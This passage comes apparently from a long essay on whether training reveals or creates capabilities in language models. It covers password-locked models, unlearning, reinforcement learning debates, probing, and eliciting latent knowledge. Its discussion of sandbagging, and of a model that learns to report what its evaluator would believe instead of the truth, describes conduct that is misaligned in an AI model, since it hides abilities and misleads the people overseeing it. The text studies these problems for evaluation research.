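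They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model gets no demonstrations, only a signal of whether each of its own answers is correct. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming when the locked model still gave some correct answers. It worked less well in mathematics, where the model it imitated was so weak that there were few correct answers to reward, and not at all when the locked model had learned to produce random tokens. If a model's hidden abilities exceeded those of any human expert, nobody could write good demonstrations, and evaluators would have to rely on this less dependable method.

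### How realistic are hidden capabilities?

The obstacle in a password-locked model is unusually simple. The lock is a mask, in the sense used earlier, and it may be a superficial one. In 2023, Samyak Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities, which more fine-tuning easily removes. Because a lock added by fine-tuning might be such a wrapper, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that had been locked later, but the number was still small.

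The researchers had also specially trained most of their locked models to do the hidden task well, so the ability may have been easier to bring out than a naturally latent one. The locked models had a prompt that drew out the ability, while the image generators that Park and colleagues studied had no such prompt for a while. Later training seems to have connected the prompt to the ability in the image generators, whereas unlocking a model only has to restore that connection.

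A model might also underperform for reasons of its own, a behavior researchers call *sandbagging*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports positive results from training-based elicitation on password-locked models, but warns that these models may be easier to unlock than ones that underperform because of goals they have developed or reasoning about their situation. The test used only ten models, all from the same base, and one detection team, which is too few to estimate how often detection would succeed.

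These experiments show that a little training can reveal a large hidden ability. They don't measure how often natural failures hide an ability in this way. They provide even less evidence about a model that stays bad at a task after training, because its ability may be absent or the obstacle may be harder to remove than a password.

### Facts that survive unlearning

Unlearning raises the opposite question, of whether training has removed a piece of knowledge or only hidden it. Developers may want to remove certain facts from a finished model, such as dangerous ones about biology, without the expense of retraining it from scratch. After unlearning, the model usually fails direct questions about these facts, but that alone doesn't show they are gone from the weights.

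Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the model had learned that. If unlearning truly removes the date, the weights should end up no different, apart from random variation in training. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The requirement is then

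I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, since any model that understands history can rule out a founding date of a million years ago.

Nobody can measure this quantity directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger looked for signs of it. Some earlier studies had measured how quickly a model relearned the facts it was supposed to have lost, which is close to a savings score. Deeb and Roger object that without a reliable baseline, we can't tell from the speed whether the facts were hidden or gone. They instead retrained the model on some of the unlearned facts and tested it on others. A model can't work out the date of one event from the date of an unrelated one, so if retraining on the first date enables it to give the second,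 it must have had the second already.

They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with facts the model had learned in its original training. Retraining brought accuracy on the untaught facts back to at least 88 percent of the original model's. This figure somewhat overstates the recovery because the questions were multiple-choice. If the original model got 60 percent right on questions with four options, a model that had lost everything would still get 25 percent by guessing, which is 42 percent of the original score. A recovery of 88 percent would mean a score of about 53 percent, or roughly four-fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing. Most of the information had evidently stayed in the weights.

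A control model supports this reading. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays, then took a model that had never seen any of them and trained it on some of the birthdays. Its best score on the rest, over several attempts, was 31.2 percent, which is not much better than guessing.

When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied the unlearning methods, two of the three methods left little to recover. They suspect that facts from fine-tuning are more superficial and therefore easier to remove. So experiments with implanted facts can make unlearning look more effective than it is, just as password-locked models can make elicitation look easier than it is.

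Failing to recover a fact would not prove that the model had lost it, because an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different way, and revealing some would then not reveal the rest. The test also works only for facts that are independent of one another. Deeb and Roger say it doesn't cover skills such as programming, and factoring has the same problem, since practice with one number helps with the next.

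*K-Bench* (2026) notes that methods that change a model's weights generally assume that its answers to held-out questions are a good enough indicator of what it still knows. Methods that leave the weights alone and intervene while the model is running may suppress an answer without changing the underlying representation.

### Models that never saw the material

The best control for an unlearned model would be one that had never learned the facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models from scratch. They used an automatic filter to remove documents related to dangerous biology from the training text, then compared the resulting models with an unfiltered one and with models given safeguards after training. All had 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but they did no better than chance at picking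 the right ending for statements about the filtered biology.

The researchers then trained the models on more than 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, across 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. If we treat a filtered model as the control, a safeguarded model that regains its knowledge with a tenth of the training has a savings score of 0.9.

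Training on ordinary encyclopedia text provides a cleaner comparison, because such text contains little or nothing about the missing facts. It quickly undid the safeguards that the researchers had added to already trained models, but left the filtered models' scores on the dangerous material unchanged. The safeguarded models had kept facts that the filtered models never learned, so the two differ in the same way as Model C and a model that has yet to learn.

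However, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They could understand the material and reason from it, so they had much of the relevant capability without the content. Filtering can therefore leave a model without knowledge of a subject but still able to use information about it supplied in a prompt.

A better test score after further training may reflect neither an old capability nor a new one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology texts to the training of some filtered models, expecting this to keep them ignorant, but the models' scores on the biology test often went up. False texts shouldn't be able to teach correct facts, and the models had none to reveal. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the test.

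### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

The best-known dispute over whether training reveals or creates capabilities concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is used to train "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks its answers, usually giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more probable. The model learns only from solutions it has produced itself, but this alone doesn't show that RLVR merely reveals what the model can already do, because people can learn new skills by trial and error.

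In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Measured by pass@k, the trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples grew. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts at each problem.

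An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The training makes the solution to problem 1 much more frequent but eliminates the rare solution to problem 2. Yue and colleagues saw something similar during one training run, when pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

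The base model could have reached some correct answers by lucky guessing, so the researchers read its reasoning on very hard problems. In a set of school mathematics, it had answered 25 such problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one sample contained valid reasoning. The results for programming, where luck matters much less, followed the same pattern.

Yue and colleagues also tested *distillation*, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model solved more problems than its base at every number of samples. Their test can therefore detect an expansion when a model is shown new solutions, so finding none after RLVR is stronger evidence that RLVR did not produce one.

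Later work supports part of this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but solved after RLVR. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. A single random sample was right 23.5 percent of the time on average, far more often than a blind guess. Much of the effect of short training was better formatting. But another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent even under lenient scoring, which the researchers regard as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

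Whether these results show RLVR creating a capability depends on how reliable a model must be to have one. Yue and colleagues count a problem as within a model's potential scope if any of the model's samples is correct. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model that succeeds once in 128 attempts doesn't yet have the capability, unless other conditions would make it succeed reliably. RLVR could then create a capability without producing any new solutions. Similarly, a darts player who hits the bullseye once in 100 throws gains an ability if practice makes her hit it nine times in ten, even if her winning throws are no different from before.

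Some versions of the argument are also too broad. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents the view that RLVR can't expand a model's abilities because it never introduces tokens outside the base model's distribution. But a language model normally gives every token some probability, however tiny, so in that sense neither distillation nor teaching Model D to factor would introduce anything from outside the distribution. The claim is interesting only when it is about solutions the base model would produce in a realistic number of attempts, as Yue and colleagues recognize.

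### Gains from random rewards

A reward that carries no information about which answers are correct can't teach a model any mathematics. Yet in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) improved a model's mathematics with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 29.1 when it was rewarded for correct answers. The random rewards, like Model C's French history, seem to have brought out something the model already had.

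*Spurious Rewards* attributes the consistent effect of random rewards to a feature of the training algorithm that strengthens behavior the model already favors. The algorithm discourages large changes to a token's probability in one update, for instance to less than 80 or more than 120 percent of its old value. For a token with probability 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. For a token with probability 0.85, the lower limit is 0.68, but the upper limit is 1.02, and a probability can't exceed 1. Random fluctuations can therefore trigger an upward correction but never a downward one, so the likely token becomes even more likely.

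In this model, the favored behavior included writing code as part of its reasoning, even though nothing ran the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that training with spurious rewards increased the share of answers with code from about 65 percent to over 90, and that more code correlated with higher scores. Much of the gain may not have required retraining. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers, describes a "spurious prompt" that improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 percent over its default prompt.

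Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation, that the model's training data probably included many of the MATH-500 problems along with their solutions. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time and answered 53.6 percent of the problems correctly from the partial text. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a newer set of problems, Qwen never completed the text exactly and got only 2 percent of the answers right.

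To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with random numbers, each requiring five or ten steps. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement and reversed rewards made it much worse. The researchers conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by getting the model to retrieve memorized answers.

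Contamination spoils the original result as evidence about capabilities, but it doesn't show that the model held no content. If Qwen had memorized that the answer to a particular problem was 7, and random rewards made it produce that answer more often, the training revealed content the model already held, though not an ability to solve such problems. In that case, the model was like the person who remembers the largest prime factor of 4,641 from a printed table but can't factor 4,655.

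However, memory may not explain everything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards using training problems that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen, and argues that such rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favors the memory explanation, but it classifies a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. This may mislabel some questions, since a model can also start answering correctly because it has learned the expected format.

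### The case for new abilities

Wu and colleagues' results on clean arithmetic problems also count against the view that RLVR only reveals capabilities. With correct rewards, Qwen's performance rose above the best of 16 attempts by the original model. The researchers think the model learned to apply its accuracy on single steps to longer calculations. Sixteen attempts is a weak test compared with the hundreds that Yue and colleagues allowed, and Llama didn't pass it. The rewards were also more informative than usual because they gave partial credit for close answers.

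Other researchers make the stronger claim that RLVR can produce solutions the base model effectively could not. The conclusion of one paper, ProRL, is in its title, *Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models*. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites it, along with a paper whose title includes the claim that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning "by composing old ones".

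*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) develops this idea of composition, arguing that when RLVR improves a model at simple steps it can already do, the model may become able to complete long chains of reasoning that it couldn't before. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model has an independent 50 percent chance of getting each one right. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, since 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy per step to 95 percent, it will solve the problem about 36 percent of the time, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. No realistic number of samples from the base model would have included a solution, yet the training only made existing skills more reliable. Whether this counts as a new capability depends partly on how finely we divide capabilities, but for practical purposes the model can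 now do something it couldn't do before.

The easier problems matter because RLVR has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and gets eight attempts at a problem, the chance that any of them earns a reward is about 0.8 percent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR tends to stay within the base model's limits for this reason, and that going further requires outside structure, such as a planned sequence of problems. If so, part of what the model gains comes from whoever planned the sequence.

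RLVR can also raise scores without improving reasoning. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained models on two types of puzzle, scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing sequence in a list of numbers. They chose puzzles with only one best solution so they could check answers strictly. Scores improved, but often because training strengthened superficial rules of thumb. In those cases, an evaluator who saw only the scores might have debated whether training revealed or created a reasoning strategy, although the models had no real strategy.

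*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) says it is still debated whether RLVR teaches new abilities, but cites several findings that favor the view that it reveals existing ones. Base models already show habits such as checking their work and going back to correct it, and reasoning models seem mainly to learn when to use them. Wang and colleagues also found in 2026 that starting a reply with a short cue, such as "Alright" for the model Qwen3, recovers much of the gain from RLVR. This seems better evidence for an existing capability than a rare success among hundreds of samples, because the cue contains no mathematics and makes success more likely on each attempt. The rest of the gain might still be new capability.

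These studies mostly used models that were small by 2026 standards, and results from short training runs may not apply to the much longer runs used to train leading models. Researchers who have looked inside the trained networks also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's final outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also finds that RLVR mostly amplifies features the base model already has, but it identifies 13 other features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear link by the end.

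## Evidence from inside the model

Retraining a model changes its weights, so an evaluator may be unsure whether she has revealed a capability or taught it. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the weights alone and examining the model's activations on a prompt. They may find information there that doesn't appear in the model's answers. But they then have to show that the model holds this information and that their own instruments didn't add it.

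### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a number is divisible by 3 when it reads the number. She gives it 2,000 prompts that each contain a different number, and records the activations at one layer. For each prompt this is a list of, say, 4,000 values. She labels a list 1 if the number was divisible by 3 and 0 if it wasn't, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the list. The simplest probes are linear:

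p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the products to get w·h, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on numbers that were not used in training.

If the probe classifies most of the numbers correctly, the activations contain information that can be used to predict divisibility by 3. This is a weak finding, because the digits of a number determine whether it is divisible by 3, and the activations presumably preserve those digits, given that the model can repeat the number when asked. A sufficiently complicated probe could add up the digits itself. The digits of 4,641 also determine that its largest prime factor is 17, so any model that can read the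 number has that information in the same weak sense.

### Control tasks

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check on probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their probes classified words by part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates the worry with the word "walk": a probe might simply memorize that "walk" goes with "verb", without reading anything about the word's role in the sentence. In a control task, the researchers give every word a random label and keep it throughout, so that "walk" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. No language model could have learned these labels, because the researchers made them up. They then calculate the probe's selectivity:

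selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the model's activations encode the property, while low selectivity is inconclusive. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with several layers, though both identified parts of speech with similar accuracy. They pointed out that a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe itself learns as well as on what the activations encode.

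Two papers criticize the comparison with random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in a control task, so the best strategy for that task is to memorize each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored about 94 percent on parts of speech and 74 percent on the random version. Its selectivity was therefore poor, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. One reason to doubt this is that the probe must identify each word to memorize its label, and the activations supply the word's identity.

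A more serious problem for arithmetic is that control tasks catch only probes that memorize, not those that calculate the answer themselves. If the researcher gives random labels to numbers and then tests the probe on numbers it hasn't seen, no probe can do better than guessing. A probe that adds the digits itself would therefore have excellent selectivity. A better check would be to train the same probe on the bare digits. If it does just as well, the model contributed nothing beyond reading the number.

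Researchers can also design a control to test for a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would recover a right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe might have scored well just by detecting how early a state came. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1, the average advantage was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

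### Changing an activation

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present in the activations. The model might never use it. To find out, researchers intervene by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

The best-known example involves the board game Othello, in which players trap lines of their opponent's discs and flip them to their own color. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published a study of a small network trained on millions of randomly generated games. The training data listed only the names of the squares played, without the board or the rules, but the network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. A probe with one hidden layer could predict the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of about 2 percent. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on a network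 with random weights.

Li and colleagues changed the network's activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite color, then let the network continue. If the network was using the board state to choose moves, it should now predict moves that were legal on the altered board, and it did. Its predictions differed from the legal moves on that board by an average of about 2.7 squares without the change and about 0.1 with it. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, so the network can't have been recalling games from its training.

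A linear probe, however, got about one square in five wrong. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later found that this was because the first researchers had labeled discs as black or white, while the network distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. Linear probes worked very well with labels that matched the network's distinction. So when a probe fails, the information may still be there in terms the researcher hasn't thought of.

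The Othello network worked out the position of the discs only after it received the moves. If, as Chalmers suggests, a network's standing attitudes are in its weights and its occurrent ones are in its activations, then the weights contained a way to work out the position and the activations contained the result. A probe reads only activations, which don't exist until someone enters a prompt, so it can't always distinguish information stored in the weights from information the model calculated after the prompt. If a probe finds the name of a novel's author and the prompt didn't supply it, the name must have come from the weights, because it can't be calculated. But if a probe finds the factors of 4,641, the model may have calculated them only after it received the question.

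### Right answers that a model never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that models have in their weights but never state. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about who had married whom, who had written a book, which company made a product, and which label represented a musician. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct answer from their dataset if the model hadn't produced it.

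They define knowledge by ranking. Take every pair that consists of one right and one wrong answer to a question, and give each answer a score by some method that uses the model. Then

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

and a model knows the answer fully, relative to that method, if K = 1. Some of their methods are external, which means that they use only the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs. One is the probability of producing the answer, and another is the probability that the model will call the answer correct when asked to check it. Their internal method is a linear probe that reads the activations after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer together.

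One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, gave these results:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
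| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model answers "BMW" about three times in four, but the probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones.

The probe gave a higher average K than any external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent, so an external score of 0.50 would correspond to an internal score of 0.70. The gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama 3 8B to 57 percent for Gemma. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2 percent under stricter conditions,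 which also required that no other wording of the right answer had appeared.

Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. It also limits accuracy in practice. Always taking the most probable next token gave an average accuracy of 21.2 percent. Having the probe choose among the sampled answers raised that to 23.7 percent, and it would have reached 32.0 percent if the dataset's answer had always been among the candidates.

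### Did the probe find the knowledge or supply it?

The probe can't have supplied the facts. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions, after removing any that appeared in the test or might give away a test answer. Nothing in those questions would tell a linear classifier who makes the Volvo B58. Training on half as many questions worked almost as well, which suggests that the probe had to learn only a fairly simple difference between this model's activations for right and wrong answers. The probe does supply a way of using the information, and the model may lack one, as Stalnaker's machine lacked the component that would have combined its two readings.

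The researchers also supplied the answer by writing "Volvo Buses" into the input. This resembles asking someone whether "dreamt" ends in "mt". The model only has to recognize the answer, though that is still an achievement when the alternatives are as plausible as "BMW". The same procedure could mislead in arithmetic. If a probe ranked 17 above 13 as the largest prime factor of 4,641, it might be detecting a check that the model carried out only after someone suggested 17.

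Luck could also explain some of these results. Every sampled answer was wrong for 56 percent of the questions, so the 9 percent is about one in six of these. A random ranking of six candidates would put the right one first just as often. Luck would explain far less for questions where the model gave dozens of different answers, so the baseline depends on how many candidates each question had. A useful control would be to insert a *wrong* answer that the model had never produced, such as the manufacturer of some other bus, and count how often the probe ranked it first.

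Calling K = 1 full knowledge also seems too generous. The probe's output is meant to be the probability that an answer is correct, and it gave the right answer, "Volvo Buses", only 0.465. That means the answer was more likely wrong than right, even though the other answers scored lower. Someone can consider one answer the likeliest without believing it. Gekhman and colleagues' definition also leaves out related facts, such as whether the model also has the information that the B58 is a bus.

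Even with these reservations, the results are good evidence that these models' weights contain facts that sampling doesn't bring out. The models are small and came out in 2024, and the variation among them is a reason not to assume any particular size of gap in the leading models of 2026.

### One cause behind many performances

Whether such a fact counts as something the model knows depends on what else we require. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed one requirement in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), using a language of 100 sentences, each of which joins one of ten names to one of ten predicates. If "a" names Anna and "F" means "is tall", then "Fa" means that Anna is tall.

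One theory of this language has 100 rules, each of which gives the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has 21 rules: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them. Both give the same meanings for all 100 sentences, so a person who understands every sentence conforms to both theories. W. V. Quine had objected to Chomsky that when several sets of rules fit a speaker's behavior, and the speaker can't state any of them, it is unclear what could make one set the speaker's own.

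Evans answered that the theories imply different causes. If the speaker has the 21 rules, a single state explains how he understands all ten sentences that contain "a". When he learns a new name from one sentence, he should therefore understand the other nine sentences that contain it at once. If an injury destroys his rule for "a", he should lose ten sentences together and keep the other 90. A speaker with 100 separate rules would have to learn each new sentence by itself, and could lose "Fa" while still understanding "Ga".

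Martin Davies developed this into an account of tacit knowledge, which requires a state that produces the performances. Tacit *belief*, in the sense used earlier, requires only that a content follow from what someone has stored. We could apply Davies's account to the fact about 4,641 by asking a model what the number's largest prime factor is, whether 17 divides it, and what it equals when divided by 273. If interfering with one internal state spoiled all three answers but not the model's answers about 4,655, the three would have a common cause.

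Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions. He required inputs with similar meanings to share a property that sends them through the same mechanism, but a network's pattern for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, replies that the patterns need not be identical. Language models represent similar inputs by patterns that are close together, and this can be enough to send them through the same mechanism.

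In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts in an older model, GPT-J. They first garbled the model's activations and restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. Then they changed weights in one of the middle layers so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually spread to paraphrases of the sentence they targeted and mostly left unrelated facts alone, which suggests that the model had not memorized each sentence about the tower separately.

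Budding calls this evidence preliminary, with good reason. As she notes, Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the network could work about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact. The common cause also accounts for only a few paraphrases, and in the experiments with implanted facts, mechanistic editing often produced one consequence of a fact without the others.

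On this account, information that does not affect what the model does is not tacit knowledge, however easily a probe can read it. But "Volvo Buses" may not be such a case, because Gemma's probability of calling it correct was 0.98. The information may have affected how the model judged answers even though it had almost no effect on which answers the model produced. To find out, researchers would have to change the activations the probe reads and see whether the model's judgments also changed.

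### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more. They propose four criteria for counting an internal representation as belief-like, and argue that testing for only one of them can mislead:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should generally mark truths as true, at least on subjects where we expect the model to be well informed.
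- **Coherence.** It should not mark both a statement and its negation as true, and it should treat equivalent statements alike.
- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on geography also works on chemistry.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it in producing its output.

The probe in *Inside-Out* scores well on accuracy by the ranking measure. One probe covered all four kinds of question, which is some evidence of uniformity, although all four concerned simple facts about people and products. Each question had only one wording, so the experiment provides little evidence about coherence. It doesn't test use, because nobody altered the activations.

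Information that is present but unused fails the fourth standard, so Herrmann and Levinstein would not count it as a belief. It can still be held content in the modest sense. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. We can learn from a dictionary, or from animal tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow believes anything.

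Hofweber and colleagues think even a representation that the model uses may not be a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is a chef. A model trained only to predict text has internal states whose job is to predict text, and a false state that does this well is not defective. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for these states, and so turn them into beliefs. Awkwardly, two models with the same weights could then differ in whether they have beliefs because they were trained differently, and no probe or intervention could detect the difference.

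### Reading out what a model takes to be true

A probe needs labels, and researchers can only label statements whose truth they can find out. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that did without them. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and trained a probe to give the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that made this quantity as small as possible:

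(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second prevents the probe from always answering 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly, and it remained accurate when prompts encouraged wrong answers.

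In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann argued that exactly one member of each pair also has properties other than truth, such as being what most people believe or what a certain website says. A probe that tracks one of these properties can satisfy the formula perfectly. They also found that probes could score well on the formula and still be poor at telling truths from falsehoods. Later that year, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding the opinion of an invented character, Alice, to the prompts. Some of the resulting probes tracked Alice's opinion. Coherence without accuracy is therefore not enough to identify what a model takes to be true.

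### What training on answers cannot guarantee

Developers might avoid probes by training a model to report what it believes. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of how to do this "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalize it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They represent the world as a network of variables that cause one another, and the model's beliefs as a second network that may be less accurate. A variable is latent for someone who can't observe it directly. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's real value, and *honest* if it gives the value most probable according to the model's beliefs.

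Their example is a model trained to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer evaluates its answers, and the model earns a reward when it agrees with her. There are two policies it might learn:

1. Report whether the code is correct, as far as the model can tell.
2. Report whether the engineer would think the code is correct.

Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples and the model is good enough to get them all right. Both policies then give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so the rewards don't favor the honest one. If the model is later given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, the honest model reports the bug, while the other, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, reports that the code is fine.

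Their main theorem generalizes this. Training may produce the simulator even if every evaluation during training was right. This can happen if the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training, and the training method does not favor any of the models that perform perfectly in training over the others. Another theorem shows that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the model can learn, every fully capable model will be a simulator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward than answering honestly.

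The proofs rest on strong idealizations. The model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, every question clearly refers to one of them, and the model is never wrong about what it observes. The theorem about patterned mistakes also assumes that the model's answers affect the world only through its reward. The main result depends most on the assumption that training has no preference among equally good models. Real training methods may well have preferences, such as for policies that are simpler to learn, and the result gives no probability that they will produce a simulator. It rules out a guarantee of honesty from training that depends only on the model's behavior. It doesn't rule out methods that also use the model's internal states, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using them to provide feedback.

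A probe trained on labels faces a version of the same ambiguity. If people supplied the labels, "true" and "what people would call true" match on every training example, so the probe might track either. Testing it where the two differ would show which. Alex Mallen and colleagues ran a similar test on models they had fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on prompts without the name and tested them on prompts with it. The best method recovered 89 percent of the difference between the model's performance in the two settings, and 75 percent when the questions were also harder than those in the probe's training. The right answers were evidently still in the activations when the model gave wrong ones. But these errors came from fine-tuning, like the locks on the password-locked models, and the truth may be harder to read in a model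 that has learned from the start to give the answers people expect.
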